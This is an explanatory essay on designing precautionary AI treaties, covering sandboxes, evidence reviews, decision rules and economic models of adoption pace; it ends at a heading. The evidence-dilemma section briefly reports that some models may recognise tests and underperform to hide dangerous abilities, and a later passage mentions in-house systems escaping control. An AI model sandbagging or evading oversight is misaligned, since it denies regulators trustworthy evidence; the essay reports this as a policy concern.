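# Precautionary treaty design with innovation sandboxes and periodic evidence reviews

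## The basic ideas of precaution, sandboxes and evidence reviews

Precautionary treaty design is the drafting of international agreements on technologies that may cause catastrophic harm, while the likelihood of that harm is unknown. Drafters must decide what states may do while the evidence is unclear, which experiments may go ahead, and how to loosen or tighten the rules in response to new findings. Negotiators of treaties on the ozone layer, whaling, ocean dumping and chemical weapons dealt with some of these questions decades ago, and anyone drafting a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) faces them again.

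### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can make two kinds of error. It can block a harmless technology that would have done great good, which is a false positive, or false alarm, or it can admit a technology that proves catastrophic, which is a false negative, or missed danger. With the same evidence, it can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, scientists ordinarily guard against false positives because a false claim distorts the work that later builds on it, while a missed effect only slows progress. Several philosophers argue that regulators should instead guard against false negatives, since a mistaken belief that something is safe can be disastrous.

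For most technologies, societies cope with both errors by trial and error. People try something, someone gets hurt, investigators find out why, and the rules change. After two de Havilland Comet airliners broke apart in flight in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin, and manufacturers built later jets differently. The crashes killed everyone aboard, but the industry and its investigators were still there to learn from them.

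Trial and error works only if enough people survive the error to learn from it. If a single failure could kill a large part of humanity, or release something that nobody can recall, there would be little chance to apply the lesson afterward. A clean safety record is weak evidence of safety in these cases, because a disaster that can happen only once never shows up in the record beforehand. Trial and error can also fail when harm appears slowly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, where much of the damage could no longer be prevented by the time scientists had proved the link to lung disease.

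Blocking a new technology is not always the safe choice. Existing dangers continue to do harm while a remedy waits for approval, and this harm is hard to see because nobody can tell which patients a missing drug would have saved. A mistaken ban is easier to correct than a catastrophe, since a government can lift the ban later. But if the ban also stops the research that would have shown it to be mistaken, the government may never lift it.

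### The precautionary principle

The best-known response to this problem is the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. It grew out of German environmental law of the early 1970s. Its standard wording, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), covers cost-effective measures against environmental degradation and asks states to apply a "precautionary approach" widely and "according to their capabilities".

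This modest rule takes one argument away from governments that would rather wait but leaves them every other argument, including expense, so it is the usual example of the weak version of the principle. Strong versions require action, put the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, or both. The usual example is the statement in the Science and Environmental Health Network's (SEHN's) *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). At a meeting convened by SEHN and its partners, 32 scientists, treaty negotiators, scholars and activists agreed on the statement.

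The strictest of the three wordings is also the oldest. In 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature, under which risky activities "should not proceed" where their possible ill effects "are not fully understood". IISD's *The Precautionary Principle* describes the Charter as the first international instrument with a semblance of the principle, and notes that it was not legally binding.

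| | Rio Declaration, 1992 (weak) | Wingspread statement, 1998 (strong) | World Charter for Nature, 1982 (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the rule into play | A threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat of harm to health or the environment | An activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature |
| What follows from uncertainty | It is no excuse for delaying measures | Someone should take measures anyway | The activity should not go ahead |
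| Who must prove what | No provision | The proponent carries the burden of proof | The proponent must show that benefits outweigh damage |
| Place of costs | Measures must be cost-effective | No cost test, but a duty to examine all alternatives, including doing nothing | Expected benefits count in the proponent's case |

The burden of proof is probably the most consequential row for a treaty, and critics often misread it. A proponent has to prove safety to a set standard before starting, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this standard need not be absolute certainty. Otherwise, an opponent would have to prove danger to a set standard before anyone could stop the activity. Drug regulation already works this way. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, cites the rule that a drug's developer must test it extensively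 and show that it meets safety standards before the US Food and Drug Administration allows it onto the market.

The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a product's risks. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to study it, whereas one that may sell until someone else proves harm has a reason to avoid studying it. One compromise splits the burden by requiring those who want a restriction to present some evidence that serious harm is possible, and those who want to proceed to supply specified information about what they are doing.

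Critics say that the principle lacks a sound logical basis, and AEI adds that it can distort regulators' priorities, give cover to protectionism and stifle innovation. Critics also say it can lead to paralysis, because precautions carry risks of their own and a careless version of the principle would forbid both an activity and the ban on it. The philosopher Daniel Steel answers with a consistency test, under which a version of the principle may recommend a precaution only if the same version does not also recommend against it. These objections apply most strongly to the Charter's wording. A regulator who applied it literally would stop nearly every new technology, because nobody fully understands the effects of any of them. The objections are much weaker against the Rio text, but a government can comply with that text and do very little.

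Most workable rules lie between the two. Alan Randall, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reduces the principle to a rule with three thresholds: a threat of at least a certain seriousness, supported by evidence of at least a certain strength, calls for a remedy of at least a certain force. Formal models of caution are attempts to work out where to set those thresholds. Randall also asks that a remedy both protect people from the threat and produce more evidence about it. A flat ban only protects people, but a ban that allows limited experiments and that governments must reconsider on a fixed date can do both.

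### Where regulatory sandboxes came from

One model for such limited experiments comes from British financial regulation. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of a new product under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed or some penalties suspended. According to the British government's case study *Science advice driving innovation* (2025), the government's Chief Scientific Adviser recommended the idea in a report on financial technology, and in the March 2015 Budget the finance minister gave the task of developing it to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers. The FCA announced its plan that November in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) and began taking applications in May 2016. It received 69 applications for the first round and accepted 24 firms, 18 of which went on to a six-month test.

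The relief depends on whether the firm already holds a licence. A newcomer gets a restricted licence, valid only for the test. A firm that already holds a licence may get guidance on how the rules apply to its test, a waiver of a particular rule, or a letter in which the regulator promises not to take enforcement action over the test. Even with such a letter, the Financial Conduct Authority kept the right to close a trial, and the firm stayed liable to its customers. In one example from the plan, a company would offer its automated investment adviser to a small number of customers, and human advisers would check each piece of advice before any money moved. Another safeguard, taken from clinical trials, was to test only on customers who had agreed to take part and knew the risks and the compensation on offer.

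The idea spread quickly. The law professor Hilary Allen, in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), reports that more than 50 countries have followed Britain in setting up sandboxes, and that regulators have used them in fields as different as driverless cars, legal services and AI, although evidence on how well they work is limited.

Treaty drafters cannot simply adopt the assumptions behind the original sandbox design. The FCA wanted more competition and worried that uncertainty about the rules was keeping good products off the market, which is the error of blocking. It had to guard against financial loss to identifiable customers, who could consent beforehand and claim compensation afterwards. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who never agreed to the test, and no firm could compensate them.

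The term "sandbox" was used earlier in computer security for a technically isolated environment in which a program can run without access to the rest of the machine. A regulatory sandbox relaxes legal requirements and may allow products to reach real customers. The FCA's plan includes a hybrid called a "virtual sandbox", in which firms would test products on data sets without entering the market. Physical and technical barriers that isolate what is being tested are usually called containment.

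A research exemption is a treaty clause that allows limited experiments with something the treaty otherwise forbids. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets states make small quantities of the most dangerous agents for research, medical and protective purposes. Unlike a firm in a regulatory sandbox, which hopes to sell its product afterwards, a scientist working under a research exemption may be studying something that no state will ever permit for general use.

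### How treaties bind states and how they change

A national regulator can loosen a rule by issuing a waiver, but few treaties give anyone that power. Treaties change only through procedures that the member states, called parties, agreed on beforehand.

A state that signs a treaty normally only signals that it intends to join. It takes on the obligations when it ratifies the treaty, or formally confirms its consent, often after a vote in its parliament. Most treaties take effect only after a set number of ratifications, which can take years. Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which deals with genetically modified organisms, in January 2000, and it took effect in September 2003. A state that never ratifies has no obligations under the treaty, even if it controls much of the technology.

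Once a treaty is in force, the parties usually meet at regular intervals in a conference of the parties, which sets the budget, issues guidance and, if the treaty allows, changes the treaty's limits. Many treaties also provide for a review conference, a less frequent meeting where governments examine how the whole treaty is working. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one every five years. Review conferences are political and can end without agreement, as those of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 2015 and 2022. An evidence review is a scheduled assessment of the science by a named body to inform a decision on the rules. Governments may ignore its findings or take them up at a review conference or an ordinary meeting of the parties.

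Changes to the rules themselves take two main forms. An amendment alters the treaty's text and normally binds only the states that ratify it, so parties may have different obligations for years. An adjustment alters the treaty's limits and binds all parties without new ratification. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on substances that destroy the ozone layer, parties can use an adjustment to speed up the phase-out of a chemical that the treaty already controls, but they need an amendment to add a new one. Adjustment is much faster, but states must accept in advance that a vote they lose may bind them, which few will do outside a narrow and well-defined range.

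If a treaty's rules are far stricter than the main technology powers will accept, those powers may never join, or may soon leave. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, a state can withdraw on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

### The evidence dilemma

Reviews and adjustments depend on good evidence arriving in time. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of scientists that the General Assembly created, describes this difficulty for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they make weighty decisions, but once they have it, "it might be too late" to make them. In its press release of 1 July, the United Nations (2026) put this slightly differently, warning that action could come too late once the evidence is clear.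 The second wording gives treaty drafters more room, because partial evidence usually exists well before clear evidence does, and a treaty can attach consequences to partial evidence.

Several of the panel's reasons for the lag would remain even if governments waited longer. Developers hold most of the safety data and largely design the tests of their own systems. Standard tests also become less useful as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models went from 36% correct in 2023 to around 95%. When every strong model scores almost perfectly on a test, it can no longer show which is stronger. Some models may also recognise when they are being tested, and could then hide a dangerous ability by underperforming.

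The panel still judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its remedies include harder tests in realistic working environments, ways to inspect what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release, with reports of serious incidents. Outsiders can do little of this without access, which a company or its government is free to refuse. A treaty that relies on evidence reviews would have to require that access.

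### The order of the design steps

The drafter's decisions depend on one another, which suggests an order for making them. The first is how cautious the treaty should be, because this determines which of the two errors is the more acceptable risk. The degree of caution then determines the default rule, which sets what the treaty forbids or permits while the evidence is still unclear. Exceptions make sense only against a default, so the research exemption comes next, then the supervised sandbox for products, then containment for experiments whose failure could affect the outside world. Reviewers will assess the results of these trials along with other evidence, and the drafter has to decide who the reviewers are, when they report and what they may see. The last step is to tie their findings to changes in the rules. The same sequence can be used to judge existing AI treaties and proposals.

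## Deciding how cautious to be

Drafters deciding how cautious a treaty should be must weigh a small chance of disaster against a likely benefit. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for doing this, which can lead to different decisions in the same case. A simple invented case shows where they differ.

### A worked example

Suppose a new technology has a 2% chance of being dangerous. It would bring a benefit of 100 if safe and a loss of 10,000 if dangerous, both measured in the same unit, such as lives or billions of dollars. A treaty could let states deploy the technology now, ban it permanently, or require a trial first and allow deployment only if the technology passes. The trial would catch 80% of dangerous technologies but also wrongly stop 10% of safe ones, and the delay would cut the benefit to 90.

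The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

| Option | Contribution if safe | Contribution if dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.98 × 100 = 98 | 0.02 × −10,000 = −200 | −102 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial first | 0.98 × 0.90 × 90 = 79.4 | 0.02 × 0.20 × −10,000 = −40 | about +39 |

The trial is the better choice even though most of its alarms are false. Of 1,000 technologies like this one, 20 would be dangerous and 980 safe. The trial would stop 16 dangerous ones and 98 safe ones, so about six in seven alarms would be false. But only 4 of the 886 that passed would be dangerous. Passing the trial therefore lowers the chance that a technology is dangerous from 2% to about 0.45%, which is low enough to make deployment worthwhile.

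The trial is worth running only if it detects more than about 60% of dangers. The expected gain is 79.4 and the expected loss with no detection would be 200, so the trial breaks even when it misses 79.4/200, or about 40%, of dangers.

The trial might also cause the disaster it is meant to detect. Let *q* be the chance that this happens when the technology is dangerous. The loss then occurs in a share *q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) of dangerous cases, either during the trial or after a missed warning. Setting 200 × (0.2 + 0.8*q*) equal to 79.4 gives a *q* of about 0.25, so with 80% detection, the trial is worth running if a dangerous technology has less than about a 25% chance of causing the disaster during it. Whether actual trials meet both conditions depends on how good the tests and the containment are.

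### Expected value

Choosing the option with the highest expected value has the advantage of counting both errors on the same scale. It also forces negotiators to state their assumptions, so others can dispute them one at a time.

For a disaster that has never happened, a probability such as 2% is somebody's judgment, and the best policy can depend on it. Immediate deployment beats a ban if the chance of danger is below about 1%. The trial beats both at any probability between about 0.24% and 3.9%. Below that range, testing costs more than it saves, and above it, even a technology that passes is too dangerous to deploy. Two governments whose estimates differ by a factor of ten could therefore still agree on a trial.

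A deeper complaint is that an average is a poor guide to a choice that people make only once. An insurer with thousands of policies can expect results close to the average, but a civilisation that gambles once may get a result far from it. An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses, and under a treaty these may be different countries.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the loss were about 19,800 instead of 10,000, the trial would be worth nothing. If it were a million, the trial would have to catch 99.6% of dangers to break even. If the loss had no upper bound, no trial that might miss a danger would be good enough. The calculation would give minus infinity both for immediate deployment, with its 2% chance of disaster, and for the trial, with its 0.4% chance. If a ban also left some chance of disaster, for instance through a secret programme, its result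 would also be minus infinity, and the rule could no longer rank the options.

A drafter can avoid this problem in two ways. One is to assign a finite value to the worst outcome. The death of everyone now alive is a finite loss, though counting the future generations who would never be born makes it far larger. The other is to stop averaging and choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe. By that standard, the trial is safer than immediate deployment, and safer than a ban if the ban leaves more than a 0.4% chance of catastrophe.

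### The option value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a planner deciding whether to develop a piece of wilderness. The development can't be undone, and the planner will know more about the land's value later. They showed that even a planner who doesn't dislike risk should develop less than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests, because building now removes the chance to act on the later information. The option value of waiting is what a planner gains by delaying an irreversible step until more is known.

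In the worked example, a government that could learn nothing more would do best to refuse the technology, and refusing is worth 0. Being able to test first raises the value to about 39, and this option value comes entirely from learning. Waiting without learning would have no option value, because the benefit would drop to 90 while the chance of danger stayed at 2%. Deployment would then be worth −112, so the government would still do best to refuse.

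The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned this idea into a legal principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know its size or likelihood, they should take precautions that preserve the "option" to prevent it later, accepting the drawbacks in the meantime, such as the delay and the false alarms in the example.

One difficulty is deciding which harms count as irreversible. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in that time does not run backwards. The word can refer to lost flexibility, which option value measures, or to the loss of something unique, such as a species, which option value does not capture. Another difficulty is that refusing a technology can also close off options. If a ban lasts long enough for research teams to disperse and their skills to fade, lifting it will not immediately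 bring the technology back.

### Preparing for the worst case

The maximin rule ignores probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the worst outcome is −10,000 for both immediate deployment and the trial, and 0 for a ban, so maximin selects the ban. It treats the trial as no better than immediate deployment, although the trial makes disaster five times less likely. Applied to everyday choices, the rule would also rule out crossing a road, because doing so carries a small risk of death.

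The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that this kind of reasoning is sound under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls:

- Decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- The feared outcomes are realistic, and not merely imaginable.

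The example as stated fails the first condition because the 2% is known. Suppose instead that the benefit was a slightly cheaper consumer product and experts could say only that the danger was realistic. Gardiner's conditions would then hold, and a ban would be reasonable without anyone inventing a probability. If the benefit was a cure for a common cancer, people would care greatly about it, so the second condition would fail and maximin would no longer be justified.

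This makes the rule useful for experiments with great dangers and trivial benefits, but much less useful for AI or biotechnology, where the possible gains are a large part of the dispute. The realism condition also brings back some of the problem the rule was meant to avoid, since separating realistic dangers from far-fetched ones takes at least a rough idea of how likely they are. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner more fundamentally. It argues that several precautionary practices from navigation together match people's intuitions better than his single principle, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong.

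Minimax regret, a cautious rule that Stewart (2025) groups with maximin in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, also selects the ban over the trial. This rule selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. The worst-case shortfall is 100 for a ban and 10,000 for deployment, with or without a trial.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposes a looser principle for catastrophes. Regulators should take special precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future. Finally, risk, where the probabilities are known, differs from uncertainty, where they are not. Only this last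 reason justifies departing from expected value. The first two are reasons to expect that governments will miscalculate it, always toward too little caution.

A drafter could apply this principle by adding a margin of safety, such as by requiring 80% detection where 60% would break even. The principle does not specify the size of the margin, so negotiators would still have to bargain over it.

#### Does precaution forbid everything?

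Sunstein is also the best-known critic of strong precaution, which Sunstein (2003) sums up as "better safe than sorry". In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein accepts the weak version in the Rio Declaration as sensible but argues that stronger versions lead to paralysis, because they forbid both an activity and a ban on it.

In the worked example, suppose the technology could prevent another equally large disaster that has a 1% chance of happening without it. A ban would then be worth −100, almost as bad as deploying untested. Maximin would not help, because every option would now have a worst case of −10,000.

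The objection defeats any rule that treats the mere possibility of harm as decisive, but not rules that compare the dangers on both sides, as expected value does, or that first screen out unrealistic dangers, as Gardiner's does. It also doesn't defeat versions of precaution that pass Steel's consistency test. A drafter can therefore still defend precaution, but only by examining the risks of the ban as carefully as those of the technology.

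### Economic models of how fast to go

A treaty can also control how fast a technology spreads or grows, and several economists have modelled the best pace. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn whether the technology is dangerous.

#### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. People learn about the danger by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best policy in the model is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest,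 adopt the technology slowly at first, and speed up once the danger looks remote.

In their numerical example, the chance of disaster starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. It does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. Under the model's learning rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the chance to about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8% a year.

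A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The first is that the damage it could do grows with its power. The second is that when output grows nearly as fast as people discount the future, most of the value lies far ahead, so a few years' delay loses little of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, however, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

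In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage, and they might start in the most dangerous sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman show that one remedy is a kind of sandbox in which low-damage sectors may use the technology freely while the others wait until a set date. Under their assumptions, some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation.

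#### Learning by doing

The 40 to 60 years depend on the assumption that people learn just as much whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harms come to light only through use, and that wider use reveals them sooner. This formalizes a common objection to pauses, that people learn little during a pause if learning requires deployment.

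An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. A technology yields a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 25% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 5. Using it everywhere for one period is worth 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.25 on average. By the end of that period, everyone knows whether it is harmful. If the government can then withdraw a harmful technology, the second period is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 on average. The two periods together are worth +0.5, so the expected loss in the first is worth accepting for the information gained.

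If the government cannot withdraw the technology, the second period is also worth −0.25, for a total of −0.5. The case for rapid deployment therefore depends on being able to reverse it. When deployment is irreversible, Gans finds that the best first step is sometimes partial adoption, which provides some information while limiting the damage.

Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which governments could mostly respond to afterwards. A catastrophe that nobody can undo belongs in the irreversible case. The objection still counts against a treaty that orders everyone to stop and wait, but it has less force against one that allows trials, since a trial uses the technology on a small scale. A trial could set off the harm, and in the worked example that risk is acceptable up to about 25%.

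#### When the firm knows more than the regulator

The models so far leave out the fact that developers usually learn about dangers before regulators do and may not disclose them. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a firm that learns privately as it develops a technology. The regulator does not know what the firm will discover, how quickly, or whether it will discover anything, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case outcome for society across all the ways the firm might learn.

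That policy combines a fixed entry fee with a hard quota on development. The regulator sets the fee at what the firm would expect to gain if it learned nothing, so taking part is always worthwhile. The firm pays nothing extra for developing further, up to the quota, so it can respond freely to what it finds. If it finds bad news and stops, society will want it to stop too, because the model assumes that the firm always wants at least as much development as society does.

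The quota deals with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the firm is confident enough to go on but society, with the same information, would not be. Suppose the firm in the worked example would bear only a tenth of the loss. At a 2% chance of danger, deployment is worth 98 − 20 = +78 to the firm and −102 to society. The firm wants to deploy and society does not whenever the chance of danger is between about 1% and 9%. Without a quota, a long run without accidents could keep the firm just hopeful enough to continue, and the harm to society could grow without limit. This happens under many policies that lack a quota, including a tax proportional to the amount of research.

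If the regulator is also learning, the best policy is to adjust the quota as its beliefs about safety change. A regulator has no basis for raising the quota if it learns nothing.

#### Why a speed limit gives the best guarantee

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026, revised June 2026) considers a firm that learns some things by scaling up a technology and others by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, but waiting delays the gains. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it either bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the benefit. It also knows at least as much as the regulator.

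The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator can use new information to set later caps, but no cap can require the firm to scale back. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it.

The proof starts from the possibility that the firm knows nothing the regulator does not. In that case no policy can do better than the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, so the value of that path is the most any policy can guarantee. The regulator sets the cap along this path, so a firm with extra knowledge can depart from it only by going slower. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society, any news bad enough to make it slow down is bad enough for society to want it to slow down. Its private knowledge can therefore help society but never hurt it.

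When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only one of the policies with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. This holds even when the regulator is also unsure of the firm's preferences. It matters for treaties because a government cannot easily bind its successors, so a rule they would want to keep is worth more than a stricter one they would drop.

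The model has only one firm, and its regulator can observe the scale of the technology and enforce the cap. Rival states may be unable to do either. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the cap should be and who should set it, and a bad estimate of the danger would still put it at the wrong level.

In 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. With hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo think the call was premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them taught people a great deal. What people learned is evidence for learning by doing. The lack of significant harm is a weaker point, because even an unwise gamble with a 2% chance of disaster turns out well 98 times in 100.

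#### What a pause is for

Waiting can also give researchers time to make a technology safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, November 2026) models an AI company that divides its compute, or processing power, between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts.

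The catastrophe probabilities in this model are inputs, and Gan states that they are not estimates. They come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which put the chance of losing control of AI at 75% at full speed. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers this chance to 40%. In a second version, the same pause lowers it from 25% to 10%. These figures are therefore not evidence that a year's pause would cut the danger by any particular amount.

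The model does help compare policies. Moving compute from customers to safety research, with most of the shift early on, lowers the 75% to 51%, or the 25% to 14%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months, but the shift doesn't delay any new capabilities. Of the policies Gan tested that also slow capability research, the best does less than one percentage point better.

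In this model, slowing down gives safety research longer to produce results before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes the world to each dangerous level for longer. Halving the share of compute for capability research would delay the end point by only about four months, because the total supply of compute keeps growing. Slowing becomes the better choice if customers could make little use of the compute freed when the research ends, because they would then lose less from a late finish. A treaty that slowed development without paying for safety work would, in this model, give up much of the available benefit.

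### The cost of delay

Delay also leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could prevent many such deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

The simplest version of the argument is an expected value calculation. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If a successful launch lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

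This is the same rule that favoured caution in the worked example, with different stakes. There, people stood to gain 100 and lose 10,000, and the tolerable risk was about 1%. Here, they stand to gain 1,360 years and lose 40. Expected value does not inherently favour caution or speed, so most of the argument is about what to count as a gain and a loss.

Launching immediately is often not the best choice, even on Bostrom's assumptions, because safety work during a delay may lower the risk. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated without discounting the future.

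| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

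The best wait is short when safety work is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the best wait in many cases. For example, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it under controlled conditions. In many of the scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. When tests can reveal how risky the system is, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing is better than setting a fixed date. This amounts to repeating the trial from the worked example over time.

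The main reply is that these calculations count only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites earlier work showing that very long delays can be best if future generations also count. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom adds that he would not endorse this narrow viewpoint all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The 1,400 years are also an assumption about what medicine could achieve, and a government that doubted it would accept much less risk.

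Delay still reduces the benefit, and a drafter can include that loss directly. In the worked example, delay lowers the benefit from 100 to 90. The benefit could fall as far as 45 before the trial stopped being worthwhile. If each year of testing removed a tenth of the remaining benefit, the trial could last seven years but not eight.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could make matters worse. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse a later one that they need. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or into secret programmes. An exemption for national security could push AI research into the military. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, making progress sudden and more dangerous when it ends. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. Several of these outcomes depend on the treaty's terms, including whom it exempts, whether it covers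 hardware and whether the pause has an end date.

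## Writing the default rule

The default rule applies until the evidence is clearer. Drafters have to choose what it covers, whether that is forbidden or allowed until someone shows otherwise, and who has to supply the proof.

### What the rule covers

A rule can cover an activity, such as training an AI model or releasing it to the public, or a capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. It can also cover a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure than the danger and tends to rise with it. For AI, the usual proxy is compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a training run.

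An inspector can check a limit on training compute before training starts by counting chips. A limit on capability would target the danger more directly, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals made since 2023 and found that most set their limits in training compute. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Other proxies for capability are harder to police. The number of a model's parameters, the values that training adjusts, rises with compute but is harder to monitor, and there is no standard way to measure training data quality.

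Which activity the rule covers matters as much. A rule that covers only release lets a company build a dangerous system and use it in-house, where it could still escape control or be stolen. A rule that covers training closes that gap but also stops models that would have been harmless.

### Who has to prove what

In established dangerous industries, the government sets the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that they stay below it. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan found this arrangement in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. American nuclear operators must show that the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. British operators instead submit a safety case, a written argument that lists the hazards and shows that reducing them further would cost far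 more than it was worth. AI companies mostly set their own standards and check their own compliance.

A numerical standard would suit a treaty better, because states that distrust each other could hold everyone to it. But advanced AI has no equivalent of the long records of pump and valve failures that nuclear engineers can work from.

Writers on AI also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, as Scholefield and colleagues summarise them, want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show danger, and asks for tests that would persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Righetti adds that a model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help anyone build a bioweapon, but one that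 can answer them may still be of little use to a novice.

While tests remain so inconclusive, whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Requiring developers to obtain such a certificate would therefore in effect ban their systems, while requiring regulators to provide equally firm proof of danger would in effect permit them.

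The standard of proof can therefore matter more than who has to meet it. In the worked example above, 16 of the 114 technologies that fail the trial are dangerous, so a technology that fails has about a 14% chance of being dangerous. If opponents had to show that it was more likely than not to be dangerous, it would go ahead, at an average loss of about 1,300. If the developer had to show that the chance of danger was below 1%, it would stay off the market, but technologies that pass the trial would still be cleared, because their chance of being dangerous is about 0.45%. So the burden can reasonably rest on the developer, provided that available tests can meet the standard.

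A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic would permit AI models by default. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Defining the threshold by harm is admirably direct, but someone has to forecast the harm, and under a permissive default that would probably be the government.

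### Framework first or restriction first

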